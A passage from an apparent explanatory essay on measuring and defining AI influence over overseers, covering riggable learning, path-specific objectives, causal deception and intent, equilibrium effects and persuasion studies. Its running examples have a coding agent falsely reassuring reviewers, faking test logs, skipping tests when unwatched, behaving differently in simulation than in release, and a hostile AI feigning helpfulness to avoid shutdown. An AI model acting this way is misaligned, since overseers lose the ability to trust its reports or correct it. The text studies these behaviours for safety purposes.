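Here R is a possible reward function (a rule that scores outcomes), h is the agent's complete history of actions and observations, and the sum runs over the possible environments μ. If the parents always agree, the child's process is uninfluenceable, because asking either of them just reveals a fact. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the process is unriggable, because the chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks. But it is still influenceable, because the child's choice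 of parent decides the result whenever the parents would disagree.

We can treat the reviewer's verdict as the thing the agent learns. The process is then unriggable if every report has the same expected approval rate, given what the agent knows about the reviewer. It is uninfluenceable only if no reviewer's verdict depends on the report. In the earlier case, reassurance wins over trusting reviewers and puts off an equal number of suspicious ones. If the agent can't tell the two groups apart, the process is unriggable, even though many of the verdicts depend on the report.

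An unriggable process can still reward manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess as white or black depending on a coin toss and normally earns a point for winning. Before the toss, the agent may switch the rule so that it earns the point if the other side wins. The process is unriggable because, with or without the switch, white and black are equally likely to be the colour whose win earns the point. The agent will still switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an uninfluenceable process is always unriggable. Conversely, an unriggable process has the same expected results as some uninfluenceable one, provided the set of possible environments is large enough.

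They also give a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Imagine three instructions to a new agent about a message in an envelope:

- Maximise the reward that somebody wrote in this envelope an hour ago. The agent can't change the past, so this is uninfluenceable.
- Maximise the reward that will be in this envelope in an hour. The agent can write the message itself, so this is highly riggable.
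- Maximise the reward that would have been in this envelope in an hour if we had not turned you on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but that tells it nothing about what would otherwise have been there. This is uninfluenceable again.

The general recipe uses a default policy π, such as staying off. For each environment, we work out which histories π would produce and what the original learning process would conclude from them:

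P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π, μ) P(R | h)

The agent's real behaviour doesn't appear on the right-hand side. In a small simulated world based on the parents example, this removed some odd behaviour. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the ordinary agent avoided asking either one, because until it asked, it could keep giving the banker's goal a probability of a half. It headed for the banker's money and expected a reward of 4.9. Its actual reward under the correct goal was −0.1, while an agent with the counterfactual goal got 0.9.

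Suppose the company rewards its coding agent with 1 point for each approval. A reassuring report raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.8. If the company instead rewards changes that the reviewer *would have* approved after a plain report, the expected reward is 0.5 whichever report the agent sends. The default here has to keep the code and replace only the report. "If we had not turned you on" wouldn't work, because without the agent there would be no change to review. Because the default keeps the code, the agent can still gain by writing code that looks safer than it is.

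The method also has a drawback for oversight. Armstrong and colleagues note that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. A company that wants to correct its agent's goals later must either leave something open for the agent to influence or settle a great deal in advance.

### Planning as if the influence were absent

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, apply a similar idea to any part of the world that an agent shouldn't use as a means to its ends. They call a state "delicate" if designers would find it hard to specify a reward for it and if deliberate action could easily make it worse. A person's political beliefs are an example. Their method trains the agent only on the effects of its actions that don't pass through the delicate state. The agent chooses its action a to maximise:

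U(a, Z[ā])

U is the reward, ā is a default action, and Z[ā] is the value the delicate state would have had under that default. Ordinary training uses Z[a], the value the agent's action produces. The method relies on path-specific effects, as do the measures for the sepsis clinician.

Their example is an agent that is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can barge the person into the river. An ordinary agent does this and collects 10. If the designers had thought to include a penalty of 11 for barging, the same behavior would have scored −1.

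When the person's position is treated as delicate, the agent evaluates every plan as if the person were still on the path. Barging and then taking the short path is therefore worth nothing, so the agent goes the long way, which scores 1. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path, because it responds to where the person actually is. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by making the agent act at random 10% of the time. It sometimes barged by accident and then used the short path, and its average score after the penalty was 0.9.

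The designers can fill in the delicate state by simulating a trusted default policy, using a rule for how the state normally changes, or freezing the state at its current value. Freezing has a different effect here from the earlier-state baseline. An agent that plans as if the reviewer's credence will stay at 0.6 has no reason to push it back there when a colleague's news lowers it. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish their method from attempts to keep the state constant or to avoid influencing it.

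The method doesn't stop an agent with no incentive to change the delicate state from changing it as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated recommender system in which users grow more interested in whatever topics they see. With the users' preferences as the delicate state, the method slowed the drift in those preferences without much loss of accuracy. But preferences drifted even when the system chose articles at random, and they drifted faster when it was accurate, since accurate recommendations repeatedly show people the same topics. The method makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is also "stable", meaning that actions taken without an incentive to change it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues regard proving stability as an open problem. As with the sepsis clinician, experiments can't identify the effects beyond a single time step,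 so designers have to rely on simulations or further assumptions.

The method can also remove an agent's incentive to warn its overseer, which is a drawback when the agent's job includes informing her. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for each release that works and −4 for each release that fails, and it has found a bug that will make the current change fail. The reviewer approves the change half the time after a plain report, so the agent expects −2. She approves it 20% of the time after a truthful warning, so the agent expects −0.8. An ordinary agent would therefore send the warning. If we treat the reviewer's credence as delicate and use a plain report as the default, the agent expects −2 whether it warns her or not. It still has a reason to fix the bug, which would raise its expected reward to 0.5, but it has no reason to mention a bug that it can't fix.

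### Informing and manipulating

True evidence changes beliefs too. Suppose two agents each raise a reviewer's belief from 0.5 to 0.8 by attaching a log of successful tests, but one log is genuine and the other is made up. If the reviewer can't tell the difference, both agents have the same influence compared with silence, her earlier belief, a fixed plain report or how her belief would have developed naturally. Only the honest-report baseline separates them. Against that baseline, the first agent's influence is zero because its log is already an honest report. The second agent's influence is 0.5 because the reviewer's belief would have been 0.3 if the agent had admitted to running no tests.

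Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, offer a causal definition of deception that uses a related comparison. They assume that every player is already choosing the best response to the others. An agent then has an incentive to deceive someone about a fact if three things are true:

- The other person's decision would have been different if the agent had departed from its best response.
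- The agent would have no incentive to influence that decision if the other person could see the fact.
- The other person's actual decision differs from the one they would make on seeing the fact.

In the paper's main example, an AI system is equally likely to share a human's aims or be hostile to them, and only the system knows which. The system chooses whether to help people, and then the human chooses whether to shut it down. Staying on is worth 10 to the system, and being shut down is worth −10. Helping is worth 1 to a system that shares the human's aims and −1 to a hostile one, and refusing to help has the opposite value. A hostile system that refuses to help reveals its aims and is shut down, so it gets 1 − 10 = −9. If it helps, it is left on and gets −1 + 10 = 9. Both kinds of system therefore help, and the human leaves them on. The hostile system has an incentive to deceive the human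 because she would shut it down if she knew its aims.

Ward and colleagues also prove that if the agent affects the other person's payoff only through that person's decision, the person does best when the agent's policy is truthful. This supports truth as a baseline, because it gives an overseer who wants to make good decisions a reason to measure how far the agent has moved her from the truth, rather than from where she stood on Monday.

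But an honest report and a view of the facts are different baselines. Suppose the change passes every test, the agent accurately reports this, and the reviewer reaches a credence of 0.8 that the change will work. The change then fails because of a fault nobody could have found. The agent's influence is zero compared with an honest report, but not compared with a view of the facts, which would have put the reviewer's credence at 0. Ward and colleagues distinguish honest agents, which accurately signal their beliefs, from truthful ones, which accurately signal the facts. They base their definition on the facts partly because an agent could meet some standards of honesty by manipulating its own beliefs. For example, a coding agent could avoid running any test it expected to fail.

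An honest baseline report can also take many forms. "One test in 200 failed" might leave the reviewer at 0.7, and "the test that protects customer records failed" might leave her at 0.3, though both describe the same result. A false reassurance that takes her to 0.8 then has an influence of either 0.1 or 0.5. True statements can also mislead if they are chosen carefully. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tells you about real recent crashes because they don't want you to board a plane. A baseline that only requires true statements would not detect this. A baseline in which you learn whether your own flight is safe would, but nobody may have that information.

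The definition in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* handles withheld information well. It covers an agent that stops an intelligence report from reaching a commander without having read the report. It also covers a system that earns its reward by predicting a diamond's position in coordinates too precise for its human operator to understand. The operator would have decided differently if she had seen where the diamond was, so the system has an incentive to deceive under the definition, although it gains nothing from her confusion. Many philosophers would object that deception has to be intentional. The definition does not cover threats. If the agent threatens to delay the reviewer's other work unless she approves, it can change her decision even when she knows exactly what is wrong with the code, so the second condition is not met.

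### Why the agent sent it

An account of the agent's reasons might distinguish the confusing predictor from the deliberate liar. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) start with how an agent's reward depends on the rest of the world. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if its decision's effect on that variable, apart from the decision's other effects, matters to its reward. They prove that a causal diagram allows such an incentive exactly when its arrows lead from the decision, through the variable, to the reward.

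If the company rewards its agent for approvals, a path runs from the report through the reviewer's credence and her approval to the reward, so the agent may have an incentive to control what she believes. If the reward depends only on how fast the agent writes code, no path to the reward passes through her beliefs. In a recommender system rewarded for clicks, a path runs from posts through users' opinions to clicks. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model of users' original preferences, which removes the path through opinions.

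This test needs only the diagram, so it can identify a danger before the agent has sent anything. But it can't show how strong the incentive is, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. The diagram is the same whether an approval earns the agent a tiny bonus or its entire reward. The test also doesn't distinguish honest influence from dishonest influence. Carroll and colleagues mention systems that choose the order of maths exercises, which are designed to have an incentive to change students' beliefs and would be useless without it. An agent may also manipulate people without any incentive to do so, for instance because it has learned to imitate manipulative writing from the internet.

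An agent may also have an incentive that it doesn't act on. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines what an agent intends. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if another action would be just as good for it, provided that the other action were guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage to claim the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob would no longer want to start the fire if he were guaranteed the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were going to burn anyway.

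Suppose again that the agent earns 1 point for each approval, and that reassurance is worth 0.8 and a plain report 0.5. If a plain report were guaranteed to lead to the same approvals as reassurance, it would also be worth 0.8, so the agent intended to cause the approvals. Suppose reassurance also lets reviewers go home early. If they were guaranteed to go home early after a plain report too, the report would still be worth 0.5, so their going home early was a side effect. The full definition also accounts for circumstances. If Tuesday's reviewer would have approved after either report, the agent didn't intentionally cause her approval, even though it wanted her to approve. Ward and colleagues prove that whenever an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world.

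The definition doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender system that is rewarded if a user watches something. It can show him what he already likes or something addictive. Both policies are optimal, and under both the system intends him to watch. A truthful agent that wants its reviewer to notice a bug also intends to change her mind. The definition also misses an agent that reassures people only out of a habit copied from its training data. If the agent would send the same words whatever happened to the approval, it doesn't intend the approval, even though its reports still raise approvals by 0.3.

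A real system's intentions can be hard to determine because we may not know its goals or its model of the world. Ward and colleagues propose guaranteeing an outcome in advance and checking whether the system behaves differently. They tried this with OpenAI's language model GPT-4. When a user who suspected a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 had intended to get the user an ambulance.

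The test gave a strange result when the researchers asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive. GPT-4 translated them, but it refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Taken at face value, this means GPT-4 translated the instructions in order to teach the user how to make the explosive, but more likely the extra sentence drew attention to the danger. The company would face the same problem if it told its agent that approval was certain, because the agent might also conclude that nobody would check the code.

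### Covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation along four axes (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) rather than settling on one definition. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. A test for covertness would catch the agent that filed its change with "approve" already ticked, if the tired reviewer never noticed the tick, but it would miss an agent that successfully flatters her after announcing that it is about to.

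It is also unclear what a reviewer must be unaware of for influence to count as covert. She may know that the agent wants her approval but not how it chose its words or what its developers trained it to do. Carroll and colleagues note that many AI systems may already count as covert because people understand so little about how they work. On a strict enough reading, even an entirely truthful bug report would be covert.

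Harm seems closer to what a company cares about. A measure of harm would count the reassuring report that leads to a faulty release. It would not count a false claim about testing when the change happens to be safe, although the same lie would have done just as much to get a dangerous change approved. Some covert influence may also do good. Carroll and colleagues mention that changing the default on organ donor forms greatly increases registrations, partly because people tend to leave defaults alone. Critics could reply that bypassing someone's judgement is itself a harm, in which case the increase in registrations doesn't by itself show that the influence was good overall.

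Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall had it not occurred. To apply it to the reassuring report, the company must specify what the agent would have done instead. Suppose the reviewer's bar for approval is 0.45, and her approval at a credence of 0.8 leads to a bad release. The report harmed her if the agent would otherwise have sent nothing, because she would have rejected the change at 0.4, but not if it would otherwise have sent a plain report, because she would still have approved the change at 0.5.

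## What if the overseer anticipates the agent?

So far, the reviewer has responded to reports in the same way however the company changes them. But a reviewer who knows that an agent vouches for everything it writes will learn to discount its reassurance. If the company then bans reassurance, she may start to read plain reports more favourably, because a plain report no longer means that the agent chose not to vouch for its work.

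*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) builds this kind of adaptation into a causal model. Its causal games contain chance variables that nobody chooses, utility variables that record each player's payoff, and decision variables. A decision variable has no function or probabilities until a player chooses a policy, which is a rule for making that decision. Every variable also has a mechanism variable. For a decision, this is the player's policy, and for anything else it is the set of probabilities or payoffs that govern the variable. Arrows between mechanism variables show what each policy responds to. If the agent's best policy depends on the overseer's policy and vice versa, the arrows form a loop.

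To solve the loop, we need an assumption about how the players choose their policies. The usual one is that they reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player could do better by changing only their own.

A pre-policy intervention changes the game before the players choose their policies, and they choose knowing about the change. A post-policy intervention changes a variable once the policies are settled, so nobody adapts to it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a practical reading for repeated games. A pre-policy intervention applies in every round, so the players can learn about it, while a post-policy intervention applies in a single round after they have finished learning.

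The effect of an intervention can differ greatly depending on whether others know about it. Hammond and colleagues use a game in which workers decide whether to go to university and a firm decides whom to hire. Half the workers are hard-working and half are lazy. A job is worth 5 to a worker, and university costs a hard-working one 1 and a lazy one 2. The firm wants hard workers but sees only who has a degree. In one equilibrium, everyone goes to university, and the firm would hire only graduates. Suppose a lottery sends only half the workers to university. If the firm doesn't know about the lottery, it rejects the other half, and the average worker gets 1.75. If it knows, it stops treating a degree as a sign of hard work and hires everyone, and the average is 4.25.

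The company's lottery over reports has the same ambiguity. Reassurance raised approvals from 0.5 to 0.8 among reviewers who presumably thought the agent had chosen its own words. A reviewer who knew that a lottery had chosen the words would have no reason to find them reassuring. The average effect of 0.3 is therefore a post-policy effect, and using it to predict what would happen if the company announced a permanent ban could give a badly wrong answer.

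### An agent that always says "safe"

Suppose that 60% of changes are safe and the agent knows which ones. It sends one of two messages, "safe" or "unsafe", and earns 1 point for each approval whether or not the change is safe. The overseer can't check the code, and she approves a change if her credence that it is safe exceeds 0.5.

If the agent says "safe" every time, the overseer learns nothing from the message, so her credence stays at 0.6 and she approves everything. Under a truthful policy, she would approve the 60% of changes that are safe and reject the rest. By withholding what it knows, the agent raises the approval rate by 0.4 compared with a truthful policy and gets every unsafe change approved. Yet the message carries zero bits of information about her decision, and she would also have approved everything if the agent had never been able to send messages.

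The truthful policy isn't an equilibrium, because once the overseer believed the agent, the agent would gain by calling the unsafe changes "safe" too. To find the effect of truthfulness, we have to intervene on the agent's policy to make it truthful, and say whether the overseer knows about the intervention.

Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, let each player know about a different subset of the interventions. The special cases are fully pre-policy interventions, where a player knows about all of them, and fully post-policy interventions, where a player knows about none. Mishra and colleagues prove that we can build any intervention from four basic operations: fixing an ordinary variable, fixing a mechanism variable, adding a variable and removing one. They also prove that we can always order these operations so that each player chooses a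 policy for the game as it stands at some point in the sequence.

For example, suppose the company fines the agent 2 points for any false message. Since an approval is worth only 1 point, an agent that knows about the fine will tell the truth. The results depend on who else knows about the fine.

| Who knows about the fine | Agent's policy | Share of changes approved | Unsafe changes approved |
|---|---|---|---|
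| Both | Truthful | 60% | None |
| Agent only | Truthful | 60% or 100% | None or all |
| Overseer only | Always "safe" | 100% | All |
| Neither | Always "safe" | 100% | All |

The third row is the worst for the company. The overseer expects the fine to keep the agent honest, so her credence after "safe" rises from 0.6 to 1, although the agent behaves as it did before. Mishra and colleagues found a similar result for the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two prisoners can cooperate with the other or betray them. If both prisoners would go free by cooperating but only one knows it, their expected total sentence rises from 4 years to 4.5, because the informed prisoner sometimes cooperates and the other still betrays.

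An agent can also gain influence by committing itself to a policy. Mishra and colleagues treat this as an intervention on the agent's decision rule that the other player sees. In one of their examples, a player who commits to an otherwise inferior action raises its own payoff from 2 to 3 because the other player responds differently. In the approval case, commitment matters if most changes are unsafe. Suppose only 40% are safe. Without commitment, the overseer rejects everything, since the agent would say "safe" regardless. But if the agent can bind itself, perhaps through code that she can inspect, it can commit to saying "safe" about every safe change and 60% of the unsafe ones. When she hears "safe", the probability that the change is safe is then 0.4/(0.4 + 0.36), or about 0.53, so she approves it. The approval rate rises from 0 to 76%, and nearly half the approved changes are unsafe.

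### The message that the agent never sends

The second row of the table has two possible results because it depends on how the overseer would respond to "unsafe", a message she has never seen. In the original game, where 60% of changes are safe and there is no fine, what would she have done on Tuesday if the agent had said "unsafe"?

We would normally use Bayes' rule to find the overseer's credence that a change is safe after the agent calls it "unsafe". We would divide the probability that the change is safe and the agent says "unsafe" by the total probability that it says "unsafe". Since the agent never says "unsafe", both probabilities are zero and the rule gives no answer. She might take the word at face value and reject the change, or she might decide that the agent's messages mean nothing, keep her credence at 0.6 and approve. Either response is part of an equilibrium in which the agent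 always says "safe" and she always approves.

The effect of saying "safe" rather than "unsafe" on Tuesday is therefore 1 in one equilibrium and 0 in the other. The logs would be identical in both, however long the company kept them. The same problem arises in Hammond and colleagues' hiring game. In one family of equilibria, nobody goes to university, and nothing determines how the firm would treat a graduate. If we force a worker to go to university without telling the firm that we intervened, the worker's expected payoff is −1.5 if the firm would reject graduates and 3.5 if it would hire them.

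The company could find out how this overseer responds through a post-policy intervention: secretly changing "safe" to "unsafe" in a few reviews. This works only while she is unaware of it. If she knows that the review tool swaps messages at random, "unsafe" is no longer evidence about the code, so she stays at 0.6 and approves. An announced experiment would therefore show an effect of 0 even if she would have rejected the change before the announcement.

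Game theorists often use refinements, which are extra conditions that exclude implausible equilibria. Hammond and colleagues adapt two of them to causal games. Subgame perfection requires each player to respond well in every part of the game that we can solve separately, including parts that the players never reach. This excludes equilibria that rely on empty threats. Suppose the overseer could see for herself which changes were safe, but threatened to reject even a safe one if its report arrived after noon. If the agent was always punctual, she would never have to carry out the threat. But carrying it out would be against her own interests, so subgame perfection excludes that equilibrium. Subgame perfection doesn't help with the report "unsafe", because her best response depends on which changes lead the agent to send it, so we can't solve her part of the game without knowing the agent's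 policy.

Under trembling-hand perfection, players occasionally make mistakes. If the agent mistakenly says "unsafe" equally often about safe and unsafe changes, the overseer's credence that the change is safe stays at 0.6 after hearing it, and she approves. If the agent makes the mistake twice as often when the change is unsafe, her credence is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.8), or about 0.43, and she rejects. Both equilibria pass, because the condition requires only that some pattern of increasingly rare mistakes supports the equilibrium. Asking which kind of agent would gain most by sending the unexpected message doesn't rule out either equilibrium, because this agent wants approval just as much for unsafe changes as for safe ones.

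A refinement therefore adds an assumption about how people reason or make mistakes, and it is only as credible as the evidence for that assumption. For example, if an earlier version of the agent sometimes called changes "unsafe", and most of those changes turned out to be faulty, the company would have some reason to expect a rejection.

### Answering for every equilibrium

Hammond and colleagues give a set of answers, one for each equilibrium that fits the observations. We can then check whether something holds in all of them or report the highest and lowest values. For the agent that said "safe" on Tuesday, the effect of the message lies between 0 and 1. Before we look at the logs, the range extends down to −1, because in another equilibrium the agent always says "unsafe", and the overseer approves changes with that message and would reject any with "safe".

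The effect of the agent's policy is much more definite. In every equilibrium of this game, the overseer approves everything. If one message got more approvals than the other, the agent would always send it, so her belief would stay at 0.6 and she would approve. If both got the same response, she would have to approve, since the two messages can't both lower her belief below 0.6. If she knew the policy was truthful, the approval rate would always be 0.6. The policy's effect is therefore 0.4 in every equilibrium, and the company can measure it without first working out what "unsafe" would have meant to her.

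Sets of answers can also be too wide to use. Hammond and colleagues model a British proposal to ban insurers from charging new and existing customers different prices. They use data on home insurance and assume a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium without randomised policies. Before the ban, 0%, 28.8%, 43.2% or 72% of customers switch insurers, depending on the equilibrium. Afterwards, either 0% or 43.2% do. If every equilibrium is equally likely, the ban reduces switching by 14.4 percentage points on average. Without that assumption, the change could range from a fall of 72 points to a rise of 43.2. In every equilibrium, however, the ban leaves customers about £29 worse off on average.

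Giving each equilibrium the same probability also makes the result depend on which equilibria we count. In the approval game, the message has an effect of 0.5 if we count only the two equilibria in which the overseer would definitely approve or definitely reject after "unsafe". But there are infinitely many others in which she would choose at random, and we have no rule for weighting them.

The model can also include a rule for selecting an equilibrium. *Equilibrium Causal Games* (2026) does this and treats a change of rule as a kind of intervention, like a change to the payoffs or the players. *Equilibrium Causal Digital Twins* (2026) requires the declared rule to stay the same across the interventions being studied. Under the rule "overseers take messages at face value", the effect of saying "safe" on Tuesday is 1. Declaring the rule makes the assumption easy to see and dispute, but the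 company's logs can't confirm it.

To answer a counterfactual about past policies, we must also decide how much of our knowledge of the actual policies to keep. Suppose the company has secretly tested its overseer and knows that she rejects changes marked "unsafe". Would she still have rejected them if the agent had earned 2 points for each approval instead of 1? Both equilibria would still exist. Under what Hammond and colleagues call the simplicity principle, we solve the new game from scratch and ignore the test results, so either response is possible. Their alternative keeps as much as possible of what we know about the actual policies, much as Lewis looks for the most similar world. They mostly use the simplicity principle because it is easier to apply, but the alternative seems better for a company that has tested its overseer.

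### Acting on a prediction

Some overseers decide before the agent acts. Suppose an overseer must decide on Monday whether to let the agent release Tuesday's change without a review. She studies its past behaviour and predicts whether it will run the full tests when nobody is checking. If she expects it to run them, she waives the review. Her predictions are right 90% of the time, both for agents that run the tests and for agents that skip them.

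Running the tests on Tuesday can't affect a decision she made on Monday. If a fault in the software made the agent skip them at the last moment, she would already have waived the review. The effect of the act on her decision is therefore 0. However, she waives the review for 90% of the agents that go on to run the tests and only 10% of those that don't. If, before she made her prediction, the company had trained the agent to skip tests, the chance of a waiver would have been 0.8 lower, provided her predictions stayed as accurate.

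This situation has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced in print in 1969. You can take only an opaque box, or take both it and a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) discusses a version in which the predictor has been right in 99% of past cases. People who take only the opaque box nearly always get $1 million. But the contents are already fixed when you choose, so taking both boxes always gets you $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one.

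MacDermott and colleagues use mechanism variables to show where decision theories differ. In their diagram, the prediction depends on the agent's decision rule, and no arrow runs from the act to the prediction. Evidential decision theory conditions on the act, E[U | D = d], so the act counts as evidence about the rule and thus the prediction. Causal decision theory intervenes on the act, E[U | do(D = d)], which cuts its link to the rule. Policy-based theories intervene on the rule, E[U | do(Π = π)], which changes both the act and the prediction.

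Suppose a waiver is worth 10 points to the coding agent and skipping the tests saves it 1 point. Let p be the probability that the overseer has already waived the review.

| Method | Value of running the tests | Value of skipping them |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on the act | 9 | 2 |
| Intervene on the act | 10p | 10p + 1 |
| Intervene on the policy | 9 | 2 |

An agent that follows causal decision theory skips the tests whatever the value of p, while one that follows either of the other two methods runs them. To measure influence, the company has to specify whether it means the influence of the act, which is 0, or of the policy, which is 0.8. It doesn't need to decide which theory is rational.

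There is a case for asking about the agent's policy rather than a single act. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, object that causal decision theory treats an agent's action as a basic part of the world that we can detach from its causes, when transistors or neurons produce it. To change Tuesday's act without changing anything on Monday, we have to imagine something like the software fault. The resulting zero is correct, but it measures the influence of a fault rather than the influence of an agent of a certain kind.

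It may be more accurate to credit the 0.8 to the agent's design. Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A trained system whose policy no longer changes usually fails this test by itself but passes when combined with its training process. If the coding agent can't adapt to the overseer's predictions, its developers are the ones who could have changed her decision.

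### When the prediction is visible or uses a copy

Now suppose the agent can see on Tuesday that the overseer has waived the review. Evidential decision theory then agrees with causal decision theory that the agent should skip the tests, because its act is no evidence about a decision it already knows. An agent that follows the policy it would have wanted to commit to beforehand still runs them. If the overseer predicts what the agent will do after a waiver, then before Monday an agent that would skip the tests expects 2 points, and one that would run them expects 9.1. The second agent expects slightly more than 9 because it can still save a point by skipping the tests if the overseer mistakenly insists on a review.

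Suppose the overseer predicts whether the agent will run the tests, and the agent runs them only if she doesn't waive the review. Whatever she predicts will then be wrong, so she can't be 90% accurate. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by making predictions depend on the agent's decision rule rather than its decision. The overseer can then predict what even this agent would do if it saw a waiver, and the diagram no longer needs a loop between the prediction and the decision.

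The overseer can predict an AI agent by running an exact copy of it, which she can't do with a person. On Monday she could put the copy in a simulated release and see whether it runs the tests. Whether the policy of Tuesday's agent then influences her decision depends on how we intervene on that policy. MacDermott and colleagues distinguish two ways to do this when an agent has a twin with the same source code. Physically altering one leaves the other unchanged, so altering Tuesday's agent has no effect on Monday's copy. The "logical" intervention, which functional decision theory uses, supposes that the shared code had produced a different policy wherever it ran, so both would change. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet say how to discover the effects of logical interventions by experiment, even in principle. The company can avoid this problem by asking instead how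 the code or training that both copies share influences her decision, since it can physically change either before Monday.

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) argues that copies also change what causal decision theory recommends. He thinks it is rational to take both boxes in realistic versions of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor relies on ordinary statistical patterns. But he argues that nearly perfect prediction would require simulating the chooser's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, as some theories of mind imply, you can't tell whether you are the real chooser or the simulated one. Your choice may then cause the prediction, so causal decision theory recommends taking one box.

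Neal's argument is mainly about people, but developers can actually copy software. Suppose the coding agent can't tell Monday's simulation from Tuesday's release, gives each a probability of 0.5, and cares about the points that the real agent will earn. Running the tests has a 0.5 chance of causing a waiver worth 10 points, and skipping them has a 0.5 chance of saving 1 point. Even an agent that considers only the effects of its acts would run the tests, because the expected gain is 5 points from running them and 0.5 from skipping them. Its act on Monday is an ordinary cause of the overseer's decision. If the agent could tell which day it was, it could run the tests in the simulation and skip them in the real release, and the overseer's prediction would be wrong.

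## What have experiments measured?

Few experiments closely resemble the company's lottery. Most of the relevant evidence comes from studies of persuasion, in which researchers randomly assign people to talk to an AI system or to do something else, then record what they believe or do afterwards. Random assignment makes the average effects fairly easy to trust, but it is harder to say what exactly caused them because each study compares the AI with something different.

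### Beliefs and money

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Each considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two health supplements. About a third read flip cards that favoured one side. The rest chatted with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear, in half of these chats and not to deceive anyone in the other half.

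The table compares the chats with the flip cards using odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the share of people who had it divided by the share who didn't. An odds ratio of 1 means the AI and the cards did equally well. "Changed sides" covers only people who initially opposed the side being promoted. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Topic | Changed sides, AI told to manipulate | Changed sides, AI not told to | Committed money, AI told to manipulate | Committed money, AI not told to |
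|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) | 3.05 (2.33–3.98) | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) | 1.38 (1.16–1.63) |
| Public policy | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) | 1.83 (1.43–2.35) | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) | 1.25 (0.98–1.58) |
| Health | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) | 0.79 (0.62–1.02) | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) | 1.02 (0.77–1.36) |

Beliefs generally moved more than behaviour. In finance, 65% of the people who started out opposed changed sides after talking to the AI with manipulative instructions, compared with 35% after the cards. The gap in behaviour was smaller, with 62% of everyone who talked to that AI staking a bonus payment on their investments, compared with 52% after the cards. Participants staked the bonus on whatever mix of funds they had chosen, so someone who had ignored the AI's advice could still stake it. This measure therefore shows how willing people were to back their final decision, which isn't quite the same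 as following the AI's advice.

The study estimates the average effect of a steered conversation compared with one-sided cards. It doesn't estimate the effect compared with hearing no argument at all, which could be much larger. In the health results, 41% of the people who started out opposed changed sides after talking to the AI without manipulative instructions. Its odds ratio was only 0.79 because it was being compared with the cards, which did slightly better, at 46%. That may be because the cards presented the arguments as reviews by other users.

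We also don't learn which people changed their minds because of the AI. If we apply the earlier bounds to the finance figures and ignore sampling error, the probability that someone who changed sides after the manipulative chat would not have done so after the cards instead is between 0.46 and nearly 1.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) combined two kinds of comparison. Across four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the first experiment, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again. Some talked to an AI system, some to a human persuader, and some to a chatbot about a neutral topic.

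The AI raised agreement by about 13 points more than the neutral chat did. The best human group was 56 elite debaters, who had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win cash prizes. They raised agreement by 8.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.8 to 9.7), and the AI beat them by 4.6 points (3.1 to 6.1). Both 13 and 4.6 are reasonable measures of how persuasive the AI was. The first applies to someone who would otherwise have heard no argument, and the second to someone whom a skilled person would otherwise have tried to persuade.

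In the fourth experiment, 2,888 people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21.3 pence (16.6 to 26.0), while professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence (1.5 to 11.6). The AI was more than three times as effective as the canvassers at raising money, but less than twice as effective as canvassers from the same firm at changing political attitudes.

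Gemini affected behaviour less than belief, while Claude's lead over humans was larger for behaviour. One likely reason is that Claude asked people to donate, whereas Gemini argued about a policy and the researchers asked for money afterwards. Hackenburg and colleagues also note earlier evidence that effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated. Their own attitude and donation experiments used different topics and instructions, so they can't show whether changing someone's attitude would have led that person to give more.

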